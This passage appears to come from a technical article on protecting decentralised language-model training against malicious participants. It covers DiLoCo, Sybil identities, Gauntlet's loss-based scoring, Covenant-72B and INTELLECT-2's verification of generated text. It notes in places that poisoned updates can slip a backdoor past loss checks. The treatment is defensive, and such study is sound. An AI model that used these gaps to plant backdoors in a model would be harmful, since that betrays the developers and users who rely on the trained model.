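Where the loss curves upwards, each step pulls the copies back together. Where it curves downwards, as it can in a neural network, each step pushes them further apart. With ε = 0.0000001 and η = 0.1, the differences come out as follows:

| Curvature λ | After 30 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000026 | 0.0000099 |
| 0 | 0.0000030 | 0.00005 |
| −0.1 | 0.0000035 | 0.0014 |

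These figures are calculated for one parameter with fixed curvature. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, which change during training. Still, the last row shows why a tolerance that suits one step may not suit a whole round. After 500 steps, the honest difference is about 14,000 times the rounding difference from a single step, and the server would have to set its tolerance above the honest difference.

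Reproducible arithmetic avoids the problem but makes training much slower. Using identical machines with deterministic software avoids it with less slowdown, if such machines are available.

### Why phones are harder to copy

Even if many phones could train on the same public data, which would avoid the privacy problem, redundancy would still be difficult because a phone probably joins only once per training task. In Aspis+, the server records disagreements over several rounds, but such records would reveal little about phones that never return, and banning a phone after its only round would have no effect.

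The phones in a voting group must also start from the same version of the model. Each must be available, download the model, finish all its local steps and reply before the server moves on. If each phone has a 5% chance of dropping out, all three members of a group reply only 86% of the time. With 999 phones in 333 groups, about 47 groups would lose at least one member and could no longer outvote an attacker. Sending each batch to five phones would leave at least three replies in 99.9% of groups, but the round would then cover only a fifth as many different batches as one without copies.

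Random sampling does help, because an attacker who controls a small share of the phones cannot choose which of them end up in the same group. If 1% of all phones are Byzantine, only about 0.03% of groups of three have a Byzantine majority.

But this relies on the attacker having few phones, or few things that look like phones to the server. Security researchers use the term Sybil attack for registering many false identities. Suppose there are a million honest phones, and the server draws groups of three at random from everyone registered:

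| False identities | Share of all identities | False updates without copies | False votes with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 111,000 | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 333,000 | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Once more than 50% of identities are false, each extra pair of copies makes a false majority more likely. Redundancy therefore cannot replace a limit on identities. The server has to demand something scarce for each one, such as a certificate from the phone's hardware or a deposit of money. These figures are also calculations, and they assume that all the false identities send the same wrong answer and that nobody drops out.

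### DiLoCo: local steps for language models

The privacy objection does not apply to groups that train language models on public data, because any of their machines can download any training example. These machines are usually servers with several GPUs that may stay for days, unlike phones, which join only briefly. The main difficulty is that ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

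Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to this setting. Their algorithm has two levels of training:

1. Every worker starts a round with the same parameters θ.
2. Worker i takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own part of the data and ends with parameters θᵢ.
3. It sends the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, which plays the role of a gradient and often goes by the name pseudo-gradient.
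4. The workers' pseudo-gradients are averaged, and an outer optimizer uses the average to update θ. The outer optimizer has Nesterov momentum, so it also keeps part of the movement from earlier rounds.

If the outer step used plain gradient descent, this would be federated averaging. A "worker" can be a whole cluster. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the ideal arrangement as several copies of the model, with fast connections among the machines running each copy and slow connections only between copies.

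Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 ordinary steps, then for 128 rounds of 500 steps with eight workers. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means better predictions of text. Ordinary training that shared gradients at every step reached 15.30 with the same computation and communicated 500 times as often. Raising the number of steps per round (H) from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Workers with different kinds of text learned more slowly at first than workers with random samples, but the final results were similar.

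Like federated averaging, DiLoCo has no defence against false updates, and its outer momentum prolongs the damage. With a momentum of 0.9, for example, more than a third of a false update's initial push remains after nine rounds.

### Runs with selected participants

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for distributed training, used DiLoCo to train a model with ten billion parameters. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 30 providers contributed machines, with up to 14 nodes of eight GPUs active at once. Each node took 100 local steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, before it communicated. To protect the run against crashes, nodes sent a signal every two seconds, and the others removed any node that stayed silent for six seconds. When four of 12 nodes disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

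The report does not describe repeating any training to catch false updates. Prime Intellect relied instead on choosing who could take part, which is reasonable with 30 known providers but rules out an open network.

The AI company Nous Research designed its Psyche network with repeated work in mind. The company's *Democratizing AI* explains that a coordinator program on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, draws a random seed that determines each machine's data. Some machines serve as witnesses and report which results they have received. Their reports are Bloom filters, compact tables that may list a missing result as present but never omit a received one. A Bloom filter can show that a result arrived, but not that it is correct. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, training pauses if too few witnesses agree.

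To check correctness, Nous Research planned to give some work to more than one machine and test whether the results were similar enough. An exact match is difficult because of rounding and because each machine holds a slightly different model. Psyche's machines share heavily compressed updates and never average the full ones, so the small differences remain. The plan combines three measures:

- The Jaccard index compares which entries two machines chose to send. If each sends 64 entries and they share 60, it is 60/68, or 0.88.
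- The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the values.
- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the values differ.

An attacker could pass the Jaccard test by sending the right entries with all their signs reversed, but the other measures would reveal the attack. Setting the thresholds is harder, because thresholds strict enough to stop small attacks also reject honest machines. Nous Research wrote that a practical implementation was "still an open problem".

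Psyche's first large run, Consilience, trained a 40-billion-parameter model. Nous Research planned to use 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but the checkpoint that outside researchers later tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion. Only approved participants could join the run. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced that it would switch to running several smaller experiments in parallel and would further train a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. The announcement does not mention a finished system for comparing repeated work.

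### Paying for useful updates

Templar AI opened its training to anyone, and so had to deal with strangers from the start. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays participants in cryptocurrency according to how much their updates help. A validator, which acts as a judge, measures how much participant p's update Δₚ lowers the loss L on a batch of data D:

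LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

where β is a small step size. The validator does this for a random few participants per round. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so it uses them only to rank the participants against one another and keeps a rating over time, much as chess players have ratings.

This score alone would reward someone who copied another participant's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own data and calculates the score twice, once on that data and once on random data. Suppose an honest update lowers the loss by 0.06 on the assigned batch and by 0.03 on the random one. The larger gain on the assigned batch suggests that the participant trained on it. A copied update has no such advantage, so over many rounds the difference between its two scores is positive about as often as negative. Gauntlet keeps a running average of the sign of this difference and multiplies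 it by the participant's rating, which leaves a copier with a score near zero.

Checks that take less compute cover more participants. Participants must submit on time and in the right format, and send two parameters from each part of their model to show that it has not fallen behind. Each failure multiplies a participant's running average by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to 24% of its earlier value.

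The payment formula also discourages false identities because it subtracts the lowest score from each score and squares the result. If the lowest score were zero, one identity with a score of 10 would count for 100, but if that score could be split evenly among ten identities, they would together count for only 10. This may not stop an attacker who wants to damage the model and does not care about payment.

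The first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Validators scored five participants per round, and the system averaged the updates of the 15 with the best overall scores. On three standard tests, the model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps. It learned faster in the first half of the run, apparently because participants processed more data than the standard program required.

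That freedom is a reason not to use replication. A vote would reject a participant who used extra data or better settings, because the result would differ from the others'. Replication would also weaken Gauntlet's test for copying. If three participants were assigned the same data, one could copy another's update and still show a larger gain on that data than on other data, and a vote would then count one computation twice.

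But an update can lower the loss on ordinary text and still contain a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape detection, and that a participant can do damage before its score falls. If validators score five of 25 participants at random each round, an average of four rounds pass before they score a particular one. To limit the damage, Gauntlet scales all updates to the same length before averaging them. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine participants, but they do not count the attacks.

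The system also depends on several validators to judge the participants. Validators deposit tokens and can lose money for dishonest work, but in this version the one with the largest deposit supplied the list of the 15 best participants, which gave it much the same power as the honest server in earlier schemes.

### A 72-billion-parameter model from open participation

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger run, training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Participants took 30 local steps in about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

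The updates were small because participants divided them into blocks of 4,096 entries and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each entry sent took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. This reduced a full update from 288 gigabytes to about two. Participants carried the rest forward with error feedback.

At least 70 different participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The remaining 7.5 included participants who failed a check, sent poor work or seemed to have copied, but also some who were surplus, so the figures do not show how many attacks there were. If an update helped more on random data than on its assigned data, the participant received a negative score. The system also scaled updates relative to their median length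 so that a very long one could not dominate.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta that was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the finished model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. Open participation evidently did not ruin the model, but a good average score cannot rule out a hidden backdoor.

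### Checking text is cheaper than checking training

Prime Intellect took a different approach in its next large project. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Untrusted volunteers only generated the attempts. A trusted cluster computed all the gradients, so no volunteer could send a false one. The volunteers still did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

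The volunteers' machines also recorded fingerprints of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator could run the finished text through the model and compare the values, allowing for differences in hardware. This was up to 100 times as fast as writing the text, because a model writes one token at a time but can read many at once. The validators checked only a random sample, usually within a minute.

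Other checks dealt with subtler ways to cheat:

- A seed based on the volunteer's address determined the problems, so nobody could pick easy ones.
- A text had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that the model considered at least 10% likely. Volunteers could not save work by stopping early.
- The validators looked at how likely the model found each token, which could reveal text from a smaller, cheaper model.

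If a file failed, the system removed the volunteer and imposed a financial penalty. The size of the penalty matters because the validators don't check everything. Suppose a batch costs C to produce and earns a reward R, and the validators check a share q of batches. Cheating costs nothing but brings a penalty P if they catch it. Honest work then pays better if

q · (R + P) > C

If honest work on a batch costs $1 and earns $1.20, and 5% of batches are checked, the penalty must exceed $18.80 to make cheating less profitable than honest work. The figures are invented, but they show how a deposit can make up for rare checks. A saboteur who is willing to lose the deposit is harder to deter.

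This shortcut does not work for ordinary training. Repeating a gradient computation takes about as much work as the original computation, so a validator would save effort only by checking fewer updates.

### What copies would cost in an open run

The runs differ in how much they rely on repeated work:

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Main check | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 30 approved providers, up to 14 nodes at once | Selection of providers | None described |
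| Consilience, on Psyche | 40 billion | Approved only | Witnesses confirm receipt | Planned, but unsolved when the run began |
| Templar's first run | 1.2 billion | Open; best 15 used per round | Effect on the loss | No replicated training |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Open for generating text | Fingerprints and penalties | Random checks of text, not of gradients |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Open; at least 70 in total, 16.9 used per round | Effect on the loss | No replicated training |

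A rough calculation for Covenant-72B shows why its designers might avoid redundant computation. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so an average of 16.9 participants processed about 200 million. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days. If every computation were done three times, the same machines would need about 243 days, and a majority vote would guarantee protection against only one Byzantine participant.

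Repeating a random 5% of the updates would add only about four days. As in Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, some false updates would get through before a check caught the sender. The participants would also have to follow exactly the same procedure and get identical results, or the system would need thresholds for acceptable differences, which Psyche had not settled. Similar GPUs would make identical results easier to get, but participants would lose the freedom to improve on the standard program.
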